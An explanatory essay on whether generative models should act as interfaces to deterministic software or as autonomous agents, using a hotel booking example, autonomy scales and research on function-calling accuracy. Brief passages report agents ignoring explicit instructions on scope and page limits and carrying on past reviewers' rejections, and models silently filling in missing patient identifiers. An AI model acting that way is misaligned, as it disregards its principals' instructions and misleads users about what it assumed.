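# Generative AI as a Supervised Interface or as an Unsupervised Agent

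## What separates an interface from an agent

A generative model is a program trained on large amounts of data that produces text, code or commands and may give different outputs for the same request. Most people first used one as a chatbot, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Companies have since connected these models to other software, so a typed request can now make a payment or cancel a reservation. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert report in *Reckoning with AI Agents* that speakers at a 2025 symposium in Oxford described this change by distinguishing generative AI, which creates content, from agents, which act in the world.

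That change involves a design choice. A model can serve as an interface, translating between the user and ordinary software whose rules decide what happens, or it can act as an agent and choose the steps itself. An argument for the interface first appeared in this form in 2023, but the difference between the two is less obvious than their names suggest.

### One booking, changed three ways

Suppose a hotel guest has a room for Friday and types: "Can I come on Saturday instead, and could it be somewhere quieter?"

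The hotel keeps its bookings in a reservation system. The system is ordinary deterministic software, which means it gives the same output for the same input and stored data, whether or not that output is right. Receptionists use it through a screen, and other programs use it through an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that the system accepts. One of those requests changes a booking, with fields for the booking number, the new date and the room type.

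The simplest way to use a model here is to have it read the guest's sentence and fill in the fields. The reservation system then looks for a free room on the courtyard side, applies the hotel's change fee and returns a price. The guest sees the old booking beside the new one and presses "confirm". The model can still misread the sentence, for example by choosing the wrong Saturday, but the price, the fee and the room's availability all come from the hotel's software.

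Suppose the guest gives the same sentence to an agent, a system in which a generative model chooses its own steps and carries them out through software tools. For each step, the model outputs a tool call, which names a tool, such as a web browser or the hotel's API, and specifies its inputs. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next call. This agent finds no quiet room at the hotel, searches others nearby, checks reviews for noise complaints and picks a room two streets away. It then stops and shows the guest the room and the total for approval before paying.

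The same agent could also do all of this without stopping. It pays for the new room, cancels the old one and sends a message when it has finished. If the original hotel gives no refunds, the guest has paid for two rooms and finds out afterwards.

The same deterministic software applies a hotel's rules on price and availability whether a model fills in a booking form or acts as an agent. An agent decides more before its request reaches that software. A model filling in the form sets the date and room type, while an agent also chooses the hotel.

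A tool call alone does not make an agent, since the completed form may also reach the reservation system through a tool call. Definitions of an agent are disputed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites the standard textbook definition, under which anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them is an agent. This includes a thermostat, which speakers at the Oxford symposium readily counted as a very simple agent. The paper's own definition requires at least one AI model in the system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, does not choose among the definitions, but its working test includes, among other things, making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and being able to choose tools and change things on a computer. By that test, the room-hunting model is an agent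 but the form-filling model is not.

A deterministic system can still be wrong. If somebody sets the Saturday rate too high, the reservation system will overcharge every Saturday guest until somebody corrects it. Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, describe a small case. A colleague borrowed Ben Shneiderman's autofocus camera to photograph a conference debate, not knowing that it focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. In picture after picture that area held a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the photographs were useless. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives a far graver example, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that the software could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and nobody trained the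 pilots to override it. Repeatable errors are easier to reproduce and correct than intermittent ones, but until somebody corrects them, they affect everyone in the same situation.

### Who decides and who checks

The three bookings differ in two respects that the word "autonomous" tends to run together.

One difference is whether a model or coded rules select the action. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* makes a similar distinction for software developers. In a workflow, predefined code determines the order of steps, even if a model does some of the work within them, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and adapts it to the results.

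The other difference is who checks the system's actions. A person may check an action before, during or after it happens, or never see it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, finds three common patterns: the agent pauses for approval before each consequential action, acts and then presents the result for inspection, or runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask.

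Reviewing an action afterwards helps only to the extent that the action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, not of whoever authorised it. A guest who later discovers an unwanted booking can cancel a refundable room at no cost but must still pay for a non-refundable one. The most important distinction for checking is therefore whether a person can stop an action before it takes effect. A supervised agent allows this, at least where the consequences are serious, while an unsupervised agent completes its actions with no person checking first.

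Crossing the two questions gives four arrangements.

| | A person can stop the action before it takes effect | No person checks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Coded rules decide** | A traditional spell checker: it looks words up in a list and proposes a correction, and the writer accepts or ignores it. *Hotel:* the model fills in the change request, the reservation system applies its rules, the guest confirms. | A thermostat: it switches the heating on below a set temperature. *Hotel:* the reservation system moves the next guest on a waiting list into a freed room overnight. |
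| **A model decides** | ChatGPT Agent, at checkout: it browses and chooses, then needs the user's approval to buy. *Hotel:* the agent picks a room and asks before paying. | Perplexity Comet, a browser with a built-in agent: once the user has sent a request, it proceeds alone. *Hotel:* the agent books, pays and cancels by itself. |

The two descriptions in the bottom row come from Staufer and colleagues, who recorded public documentation up to the end of 2025, and may be out of date because vendors often change these settings. A product can also belong to more than one cell. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for sales and support work, requires approval by default when a customer sets an agent up, but Staufer and colleagues found that agents that start automatically, such as when a database record changes, can run in the background without approval. *Externalization in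 LLM Agents* describes autonomy as a setting of the software around the model that can be adjusted for each task and tool. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual actions than whole brands.

Systems in different cells also fail in different ways. A thermostat with a faulty sensor overheats the house in the same way every day. The safety of an agent that asks before paying depends on how closely a person checks each request, and people sometimes approve requests without checking them carefully. Describing both systems as "automation with some risk" hides the fact that a designer would have to fix different problems in each.

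### Two scales of autonomy

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles, at a time when fully autonomous ones were out of reach, and described ten levels of sharing a decision between a human and a computer. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then always reports back, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human altogether.

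The scale measures how a human and a computer divide the work of one decision. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how much the computer contributes to the choice. From level 5 onwards, the computer always makes the choice, and the levels differ only in the human's opportunity to check it or hear about it. The original scale was more precise than the list usually cited. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to it in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* and found a three-page table that treated selecting, approving, starting and reporting an action as separate functions. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied the levels to whole systems. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

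Even the full version of the scale has one column for the human and one for "the computer", and doesn't show how the computer arrives at its choice. A spell checker that replaces a word when the writer clicks and ChatGPT Agent paying after the user approves both match level 5, although the spell checker consults a word list and ChatGPT Agent may choose a different product tomorrow from the same request. This distinction was unnecessary in 1978, when there was no generative model to tell apart from ordinary code, but its absence limits the scale's usefulness now.

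Later work replaced the single line with more than one scale but did not add the missing distinction. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided automation into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so that a system could be highly automated in one of these and hardly at all in another. Shneiderman (2020) objected that a single line implies that more automation always means less human control. He put automation and control on separate axes and argued that designers should usually aim high on both, with exceptions such as airbags, which leave no time for anyone to intervene. His automation axis still measures how much a computer does, so it would not separate the two rows of the table.

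Feng and colleagues name each level of their autonomy scale for AI agents after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with it. A consultant gives preferences and feedback when asked, while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. In the hotel case, an agent that asks whether quiet matters more than price treats the guest as a consultant. If it picks the room and asks only for a yes or no, the guest is an approver.

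Autonomy on this scale is usefully defined as the developer's decision, separate from the model's capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every step. But this scale, too, leaves out whether the model or a coded rule makes the decision. For example, a hotel could build two versions of its assistant. In one, a coded rule sets the fee for a late change and the model passes it on. In the other, the model judges whether the guest's excuse deserves a waiver. Both show the guest an amount and wait for a click, so the guest's role is the same and both versions are at the same level. Yet only the second could quote two guests different fees for identical changes.

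An "approver" on this scale doesn't have to be a person. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, because agents increasingly give work to other agents. An agent can therefore operate at the approver level while another model does all the approving. A system that has only an automated reviewer (a model or program in the approver's position) is unsupervised in the sense that matters to the guest, however good the reviewer is. Supervision also depends on what triggers the request for approval. Code that halts every payment ensures that the guest sees each one, but if the model has to judge which actions are consequential enough to mention, the check depends on the same model it is meant to check. Feng and colleagues list that judgement among their open problems.

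Newer scales have not settled the matter. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an organisation allows an agent to do, not what the agent could do. Its middle level can be met by human approval, reversibility or some other safeguard, so an agent that asks before paying could get the same grade as one that books a refundable room without asking. The vocabulary is also still confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and scales, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues, using Feng's levels, place Comet between 4 and 5 and some business agents at 5. Presumably "fully autonomous" means able to cope with anything in the first case and running unchecked in the second.

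### The debate of 1997

The choice between an interface and an agent predates generative AI. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences on user interfaces. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people act on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and see the effect at once. He argued that users who can predict a system's behavior will take responsibility for what they do with it. Maes replied that computing had become too complex and its users too busy for that, and that people would have to delegate to software much as they let a travel agent buy a ticket based on their known preferences. One of her examples was Kasbah, a marketplace in which a user could tell a selling agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months.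 Like a thermostat, such an agent follows coded rules that nobody checks, so delegation does not require a generative model. Shneiderman and Maes ended up partly agreeing. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and agreed that users must be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms beneath an interface that stays predictable. Maes also said that she had kept to applications in which an error does little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing.

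## The argument for keeping decisions out of the model

Shneiderman's worry about unpredictable agents gained force when generative models arrived. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published a blog essay that turned this worry into a rule for designing software. *AI isn't the app, it's the UI* (user interface) holds that a model should pass a person's intentions to ordinary software, let that software make the decisions, and then describe the results.

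### Five premises

The essay argues informally, but its case comes down to five premises:

1. A generative model's output is probabilistic, so nobody can say in advance exactly what it will be.
2. No constraint on a model reduces the chance of a broken rule to zero. A second model can add little more than a suggestion, and code that filters the output cannot anticipate everything the model might produce.
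3. Ordinary code can guarantee that a rule holds, and programmers can sometimes prove by formal logic that it does.
4. Models are good at translating between human language and the fixed formats that software accepts.
5. Unpredictability is intrinsic to the way models work, so later models will have it too.

If all five are true, any rule that matters belongs in code, and the model should translate on either side of it.

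The premises rest on the essay's account of a model as an "imitation engine" for stochastic systems, whose randomness people can describe but not predict. Human language is the main example. The product is valuable because it imitates something unpredictable, so no engineer could remove the unpredictability and keep the value. In an ordinary program, pressing K on a keyboard should produce a K every time, and if another letter appears, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it for good. A programmer can adjust, retrain and retest a faulty model, but cannot point to the fault and know that it has gone.

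The essay also endorses the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The design argument doesn't depend on it, because a pocket calculator follows its rules without understanding them, and people break rules they do understand.

### Three questions for the hotel

The essay offers three questions for judging a use. Must the job obey some rule without exception? Would it be unacceptable for the model to occasionally do the opposite of what people expect? Would a person find the output hard to check? A yes to any of these makes the use high-risk. The hotel guest who wants a quieter room on Saturday gets different answers from each version of the booking assistant.

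| | The model fills in the change form | The agent asks before paying | The agent pays and cancels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the model obey a binding rule?** | No. The reservation system sets the price and the fee. | Yes, if the guest's budget exists only as a sentence in the request. | Yes. The budget and the order of paying and cancelling both depend on the model. |
| **Is an occasional opposite result unacceptable?** | No. The guest sees the wrong date and doesn't confirm. | Usually not. The guest can refuse the room. | Yes, if the old room is non-refundable. |
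| **Is the output hard to check?** | No. The old and new bookings appear side by side. | Partly. The guest sees the chosen room but not the ones the agent rejected. | Yes. The guest learns of the booking afterwards. |

These answers fit the essay's argument only because each question is about the model's own part of the job. A hotel booking as a whole involves many binding rules, such as the cancellation policy, so a designer who asked about the whole application would answer yes even for the form-filling model, the design the essay recommends.

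The questions also don't cover how often errors happen or how much they cost. The answers are the same for a model that picks the wrong date once in ten requests and one that does so once in ten million. The questions help identify where a model could do harm, but they aren't enough to decide whether a hotel should accept the risk.

### A game developer's version

Peter Sergeant, who builds computer-controlled characters for an online game, reached almost the same design in a different way in April 2025. In his article *Get the hell out of the LLM as soon as possible*, he advises programmers to use a large language model (LLM), a generative model trained mainly on text, only as an interface between the user and the application's own code.

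One of Sergeant's examples is a chess program that people play by sending messages. When a player types that the bishop should take the knight, the model turns the sentence into a move and passes it to a specialized chess engine, which keeps track of the board and picks the reply. A language model might manage the whole game, but when he wrote, it would have played worse, more slowly and at greater cost than the engine.

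His other example comes from fantasy games. A player announces an attack with a vorpal sword, a magic weapon. The model should turn the announcement into a command that names the target and the weapon, and the game's code should check whether the player owns the sword and calculate the damage. This example is more useful for a business because it separates what a user claims from what the database contains. A hotel guest who writes "as a gold member I don't pay change fees" may, like the player, be claiming something they don't have. If the model relies on the conversation alone, the guest pays no fee, but if the reservation system looks up the membership, the claim doesn't affect the fee.

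Sergeant gives practical reasons for the division. A programmer can test a coded fee rule by entering dates and comparing the results with the right answers, while tests of a model only sample what it might do. When a coded rule goes wrong, somebody can trace the steps behind the result. Version control, software that records every change to a program, shows who altered the rule and when. Running the rule costs almost nothing, whereas every call to a model costs money and may hit the supplier's usage limits.

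Sergeant's argument does not depend on models staying bad at chess. He expects them to handle all his examples reasonably well before long, and he compares the belief that some task will always defeat them to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. He thinks code will still be cheaper to run and easier to understand, maintain and audit. His argument is stronger than the 2023 essay's because it requires only that code keep an advantage at the jobs it can do, not that models have a permanent defect.

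In the forum discussion that followed, *Don't let an LLM make decisions or execute business logic* (2025), a commenter exposed a weakness in his position by quoting his claim that nobody can work out why a model made a decision alongside his claim that models are good at working out what a user wants and sending the request to the right part of the system. Choosing where to send a request is also a decision. If the model treats a complaint about noise as a request to change rooms, the reservation system will correctly process the wrong request. The design leaves the model with fewer decisions, in places where code or the guest has some chance of catching a mistake, but interpreting a request still involves judgement.

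### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers have an obvious reply to the claim that probabilistic output disqualifies a model. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, a blog post that likens models to compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions), points out that engineering largely consists of building reliable systems from unreliable components. Computers already run tasks in an unpredictable order and clear their memory at unpredictable moments, and higher layers of software hide this from users. On this view, programmers can manage a model the same way, with clear specifications, tests, and feedback that includes human checks.

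The reply defeats any argument that a model is unfit to decide simply because it is probabilistic. The essay concedes that a cosmic ray can make an ordinary computer malfunction. No system has a failure rate of exactly zero, so the size of the rate matters. Suppose a model breaks a rule once in 10,000 bookings and a hotel chain handles 50,000 bookings a year. The chain should expect about five violations a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. Putting five guests on the wrong floor would be a nuisance, but giving five guests somebody else's card details would be a serious breach of privacy.

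Adding checks lowers the error rate, but by how much depends on whether the checks fail independently. If a model errs on one booking in 100 and a reviewer independently misses one error in 100, one booking in 10,000 goes wrong. If the reviewer is a second copy of the same model, it might misread "next Saturday" in the same way, and then the check adds very little.

A check must also be able to stop work that fails it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that human experts found later. The agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They also ignored explicit instructions about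 how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be, so both papers failed the technical requirements for submission to a conference. A short program could have enforced the page limit by rejecting any longer file.

So the engineering reply is close to the essay's design. Tests and functional checks make a system of models reliable when those checks are ordinary software that can reject a model's output.

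Another response is to remove the randomness. Many models have a temperature setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and developers can set it to zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this wherever the model allowed it and still got different results from identical runs, because of small rounding differences and variations in how busy servers process requests. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and on a simulated airline service desk, where agents changed bookings and issued refunds.

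Each model attempted each task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency score for the task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its results are perfectly predictable. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Scores were low for every model.

Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A deterministic model could still have that fault, always giving one answer to "cancel my subscription" and a different one to "end my plan". Guests rarely type the same sentence twice, so a hotel needs similar requests to get similar treatment, which determinism alone doesn't ensure.

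### Fallible staff and incomplete rules

Hotels already trust important decisions to people who sometimes break rules. A receptionist may waive a fee for a friend or forget to check a passport, and no amount of training reduces the chance to zero. It is hard to see why the same risk should disqualify a model. The essay never compares the model's error rate with the receptionist's, which would be the fair test. That comparison would have to be redone every year, because recent models break far fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules markedly less often at the airline desk. The most common remaining fault was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

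But a sensible hotel doesn't rely only on the receptionist's obedience. Its software can refuse a refund above a set amount unless a manager enters a code, however persuasive the guest is. The same method works for a model. The essay overstates its case because, although nobody can guarantee what a model will output, a designer can guarantee that some outputs have no effect. If the request to change a booking has no field for the fee, nothing the model writes in that request can change the fee.

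Code can enforce binding rules on agents as well. An agent that shops with a payment card capped at $200 cannot spend $300, whatever steps it chooses. The premise about constraints therefore supports putting binding rules into code, but it gives no reason to prefer an interface to an agent. The further reason needed for that preference is that some of what the guest cares about, such as not staying beside a nightclub, is never written into code.

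Code is guaranteed to apply a rule as written, which is a weakness in cases the writer never imagined. Suppose a hotel charges for any change made within 48 hours of arrival, and a burst pipe floods a guest's room the day before they arrive. A receptionist would move the guest for free, but the reservation system would charge the fee because its rule requires it. Programmers can add exceptions for floods and power cuts, but they will still miss some cases.

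The essay assumes that rules can represent most of what people want from computers. Where they can't, a person or a model has to exercise judgement, because code will produce wrong answers with no sign of doubt. The hotel could send unusual cases to staff. It could also let a model propose a waiver up to a limit set in code of, say, $50, which leaves the model a real decision but caps the cost of a bad one.

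### What models can now do

The essay's account of what models can and can't do has aged badly. It took their trouble with basic arithmetic as a sign that they only print patterns, and said of AI that "the only thing it can't do is something it's never seen". It also warned against using models as a shortcut to critical code. It told readers who asked about the next few years that the biggest limitations were permanent.

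In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as source code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The code ran to 17 million lines. The work took months of repeated, expert-guided exchanges with Claude, according to a press report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). However, OpenAI had released 377 results the month before, most of them from a single prompt. Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, though its argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, as a human mathematician's would.

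That disposes of the idea that models can do little more than translate and imitate. The way in which mathematicians came to trust the proof is another matter, and it favours the essay. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the result on four grounds:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
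- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the right one.
- Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Claude did far more than translate, but its work was accepted only if it passed checks by deterministic software. The checkers were separate programs, so they were unlikely to all share a fault. People still had to make sure that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because proof-checking software cannot check whether the statement being proved is the intended one.

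Progress in software has been great but less even. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The one human intervention, which was avoidable, came when the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

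As models get better at programming, the claim that they can't make decisions weakens, but the practical case for having code make the routine ones gets stronger. Writing rules in code used to require expensive programmers, which was a good reason to let a model improvise. An early blog post by skybrian, *Generative AI is good at cooperating with people*, proposed a third option, in which the model helps a person write a script (a short program) that then runs without either of them. This gets cheaper as models improve at programming.

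### Tasks that software cannot mark

AI has progressed quickly on proofs and programs partly because a computer can check them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks of this kind and on open-ended ones. They were discussing whether AI can automate AI research, and their evidence is the experiment with two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

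Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. A repeat of one task with a different model and different supporting software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result probably isn't due to a single bad setup.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. In March 2026, for example, GPT-5.4 could not complete any task in a demanding test of realistic legal work, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd allows that AI may be improving more slowly at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

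His figures are good evidence against a permanent barrier but poor grounds for letting a model act unchecked today, since they show a system completing only 16% of legal tasks. The two sides differ less than their titles suggest on how much a designer should delegate this year.

The distinction reveals a gap in the 2023 design, because delegation is most attractive for the requests that coded checks are least able to handle. Code is best at enforcing rules that can be stated exactly, such as a price limit or a cancellation deadline. Whether a room is "somewhere quieter" depends on the street, the floor, the reviews and the guest, and no reservation system has a complete rule for it. The interface offers the guest a courtyard room because that is the closest match among the software's fields. An agent can look beyond those fields, but no program can confirm that it chose well.

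In a September 2026 note, Narayanan drew a more permissive conclusion than the essay. He expects people to hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He argues that people need not take part in every task as long as the whole process keeps enough points where they can exercise oversight. In reaching this view, he set aside his own group's findings about agents' poor judgement, because he thought better models might soon overcome it.

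### Audit and predictability

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows that verifying a proof doesn't settle every objection to it. In the *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no human being could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The certification resolved the doubt about correctness, but, as Torres notes, the checks do not explain the proof.

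Hotels face a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a guest disputes a $40 fee. If a coded rule set the fee, the hotel can find the line responsible, see when someone last changed it, and run the same booking again to get $40. If a model set it, the hotel can keep a full log of the inputs and outputs, but a second run might give $25. The hotel can ask the model for a reason, but the model will generate an answer that may not describe how it arrived at the figure. Sergeant credits researchers with great strides in looking inside models but still considers a general language model a nightmare to inspect. Their methods may eventually close some of this gap, but higher scores on reasoning tests won't.

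Predictability has improved, though much more slowly than ability. Over 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability at the airline desk and hardly any on the general assistant tasks, while accuracy rose substantially. Models became better at estimating how likely they were to be right, but not much more consistent. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of tackling a task. This trend could change, so it doesn't prove the essay's claim that unpredictability is intrinsic. It does show that a hotel can't infer consistency from a model's success at harder work.

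Sergeant's comparison will hold for any rule that somebody can write out in full, however much models improve. A perfect model would apply the change fee exactly as the code does, but it would cost more, and the hotel would have to keep testing it to know that it was still perfect. For other decisions, the case for keeping them out of the model depends on how often it errs, how much harm an error does and who would notice. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because a person reviews an assistant's work before it takes effect. That review prevents harm only if the person notices the failures.

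## How a request becomes a command that software can check

A guest's review works best as one of several checks. Before the guest sees anything, the hotel's software can reject many faulty requests if the model writes them in a form the software can test.

That form is a typed command: a request in a fixed format, with named fields and permitted values, that software can check before running it. Say that today is Thursday 10 December 2026 and the guest has a room for Friday. The guest types the same request as before, "Can I come on Saturday instead, and could it be somewhere quieter?", and the model produces this:

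```
{
  "command": "change_booking",
  "booking_number": "48213",
  "new_arrival": "2026-12-12",
  "room_type": "courtyard"
}
```

The hotel's programmers defined the command, its fields and the permitted room types (street side, courtyard or suite) in advance. *Hybrid architectures*, a chapter of an online guide to using AI in business software, describes the same arrangement for a buyer who wants to know which items are running low at the Atlanta warehouse. The model outputs the name of a stock query and the warehouse code ATL, and ordinary code runs the query, so the model never accesses the database itself.

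The hotel command contains two interpretations. The model took "Saturday" to mean the 12th and "somewhere quieter" to mean the courtyard. The command also leaves out whether the guest would still come on Saturday if only a street-side room were free, because no field records this.

### What each check catches

| Step | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| **Format check.** Are all the fields there, and does each hold a permitted value? | A missing date, the word "Saturday" in place of a date, a room type called "quiet" | The wrong Saturday |
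| **Business-rule check.** Does the booking belong to this guest? Is a courtyard room free? What fee applies? | Somebody else's booking number, a date in the past, a full hotel | The wrong Saturday, if a room is free that night |
| **Confirmation.** The guest sees the old and new bookings and the price. | The wrong Saturday, if the guest notices it | Anything the screen leaves out, such as a wedding party in the courtyard |
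| **Execution.** The reservation system repeats the rule check and saves the change. | A room that somebody else booked while the guest was reading | Any mistake the guest has confirmed |
| **Explanation.** The guest reads what happened and why. | A misunderstanding that the guest spots afterwards | A convincing reason that isn't the real one |

Software can check the format after the model has finished writing, or enforce it as the model writes. A model produces text in small pieces, choosing each from many candidates. Constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the format, so the model cannot write "quiet" in a field that allows only three room types.

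Rewording an error code is easy for a model. In *Get the hell out of the LLM as soon as possible*, Sergeant gives the example of a game that returns "insufficient_funds", which the model turns into a message about not having enough gold. Explaining a decision is riskier. If the hotel charges $40 because the guest made the change less than 48 hours before arrival, but the model receives only the two bookings and the fee, it may wrongly attribute the fee to higher weekend prices. *Hybrid architectures* recommends giving the model the deterministic system's own record of which rule applied, so that it doesn't have to guess.

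*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant that avoids the problem by keeping the results from the model. The assistant answers clinicians' questions about a program that predicts heart disease. The model writes function calls, another name for typed commands. The assistant's own software runs them, and fixed templates display the output. The model never receives the results, so it cannot misquote them, and patients' records never reach the company that hosts the model. However, the model also cannot summarise the results or detect that they look odd.

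### Two people called Sam

Forcing a model's output into a fixed format guarantees that the command is well formed, but not that it is correct. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, examined the failed function calls of seven leading models and found that only 2.1% broke the format. The rest were valid calls with wrong values.

Tighter limits on a command's values do not stop a model from choosing a wrong value that is allowed. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a home-automation system. Some requests named devices that the building did not have, so the models should have done nothing. Instead, they issued 70 commands, 53 of which named a real device that was the wrong one. A rule allowing only real devices would have permitted all 53. In the other 17 cases, it would have forced the model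 to choose a real device unless doing nothing remained an option.

A payment shows the difficulty most clearly. A bank customer types "send 500 to Sam" and has two saved payees of that name, Sam Okafor, a flatmate, and Sam Reyes, a builder. The model produces this:

```
{
  "command": "send_payment",
  "payee_id": "P-207",
  "amount": 500,
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

The command passes the bank's checks because its format is correct, P-207 is a real payee, the account holds enough money and the amount is below the daily limit. But the model chose the wrong payee. P-207 is Sam the builder, and the customer meant Sam the flatmate. The checks only establish whether a payment is allowed, and they would have passed for either Sam because nothing in the bank's data shows which one the customer meant.

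A better command would move part of that decision back into code. If the field held the name as the customer typed it, the bank's software could search the list of payees, find two matches and ask the customer which one to pay. A programmer could also write a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the Sam whom the customer paid most recently. That rule would be predictable, but it would send some payments to the wrong person. Neither method helps a customer who has one Sam saved and means another, because the search finds only one match.

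Leaving the model to notice missing information is less reliable. Barbu and colleagues gave six models 34 requests that left out something essential, such as which patient the question was about. The correct response was to ask, and the models did so between 50% and 91% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user, while two versions of Google's Gemma 4 did not.

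Another approach, proposed in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), is to estimate how uncertain a model is about each call, so that software can refuse the uncertain ones before they run. Yu and colleagues found a strong signal of uncertainty inside the models by training a simple classifier on a model's internal state just before it wrote a value. Given one right value and one wrong one, the classifier scored the right one higher 98.6% of the time. On a different set of tasks, that figure fell to 77% for one model and 71% for another, so each new use needs its own classifier. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the internal state.

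### How often the translation is right

Accuracy depends heavily on how much freedom the command allows. The best result comes from the home-automation test, where a typical command switches one device on or off. Kasnesis and colleagues took 116 requests from a household and an office and gave each model the full list of devices. A response counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right actions, because an unwanted action in a house is worse than no action. Claude Sonnet 5 got 99.1% right, and Gemma 4 12B, which ran on a single local machine, got 95.7%. A smaller Gemma model wrongly acted on 87.2% of the requests for devices that weren't there.

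Barbu and colleagues ran a broader test with 20 functions and 343 conversation turns, in which users changed patients, corrected themselves and asked for things the system couldn't do. The six models, all small or inexpensive, followed the required format in at least 98.5% of cases, but chose the right function with the right values in 72% to 90%.

Scores fall further when the values are complicated. Yu and colleagues told each model which function to call, so it only had to fill in the fields, and they counted a call as wrong if any field was wrong. Across seven sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored between 32% and 84% after seeing three worked examples. The lowest score was on tasks where a value often has to come from the output of an earlier call. One of their harder cases, which is much more complicated than changing a hotel booking, requires the model to find a database's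 identifier in an earlier result and convert Beijing time to UTC.

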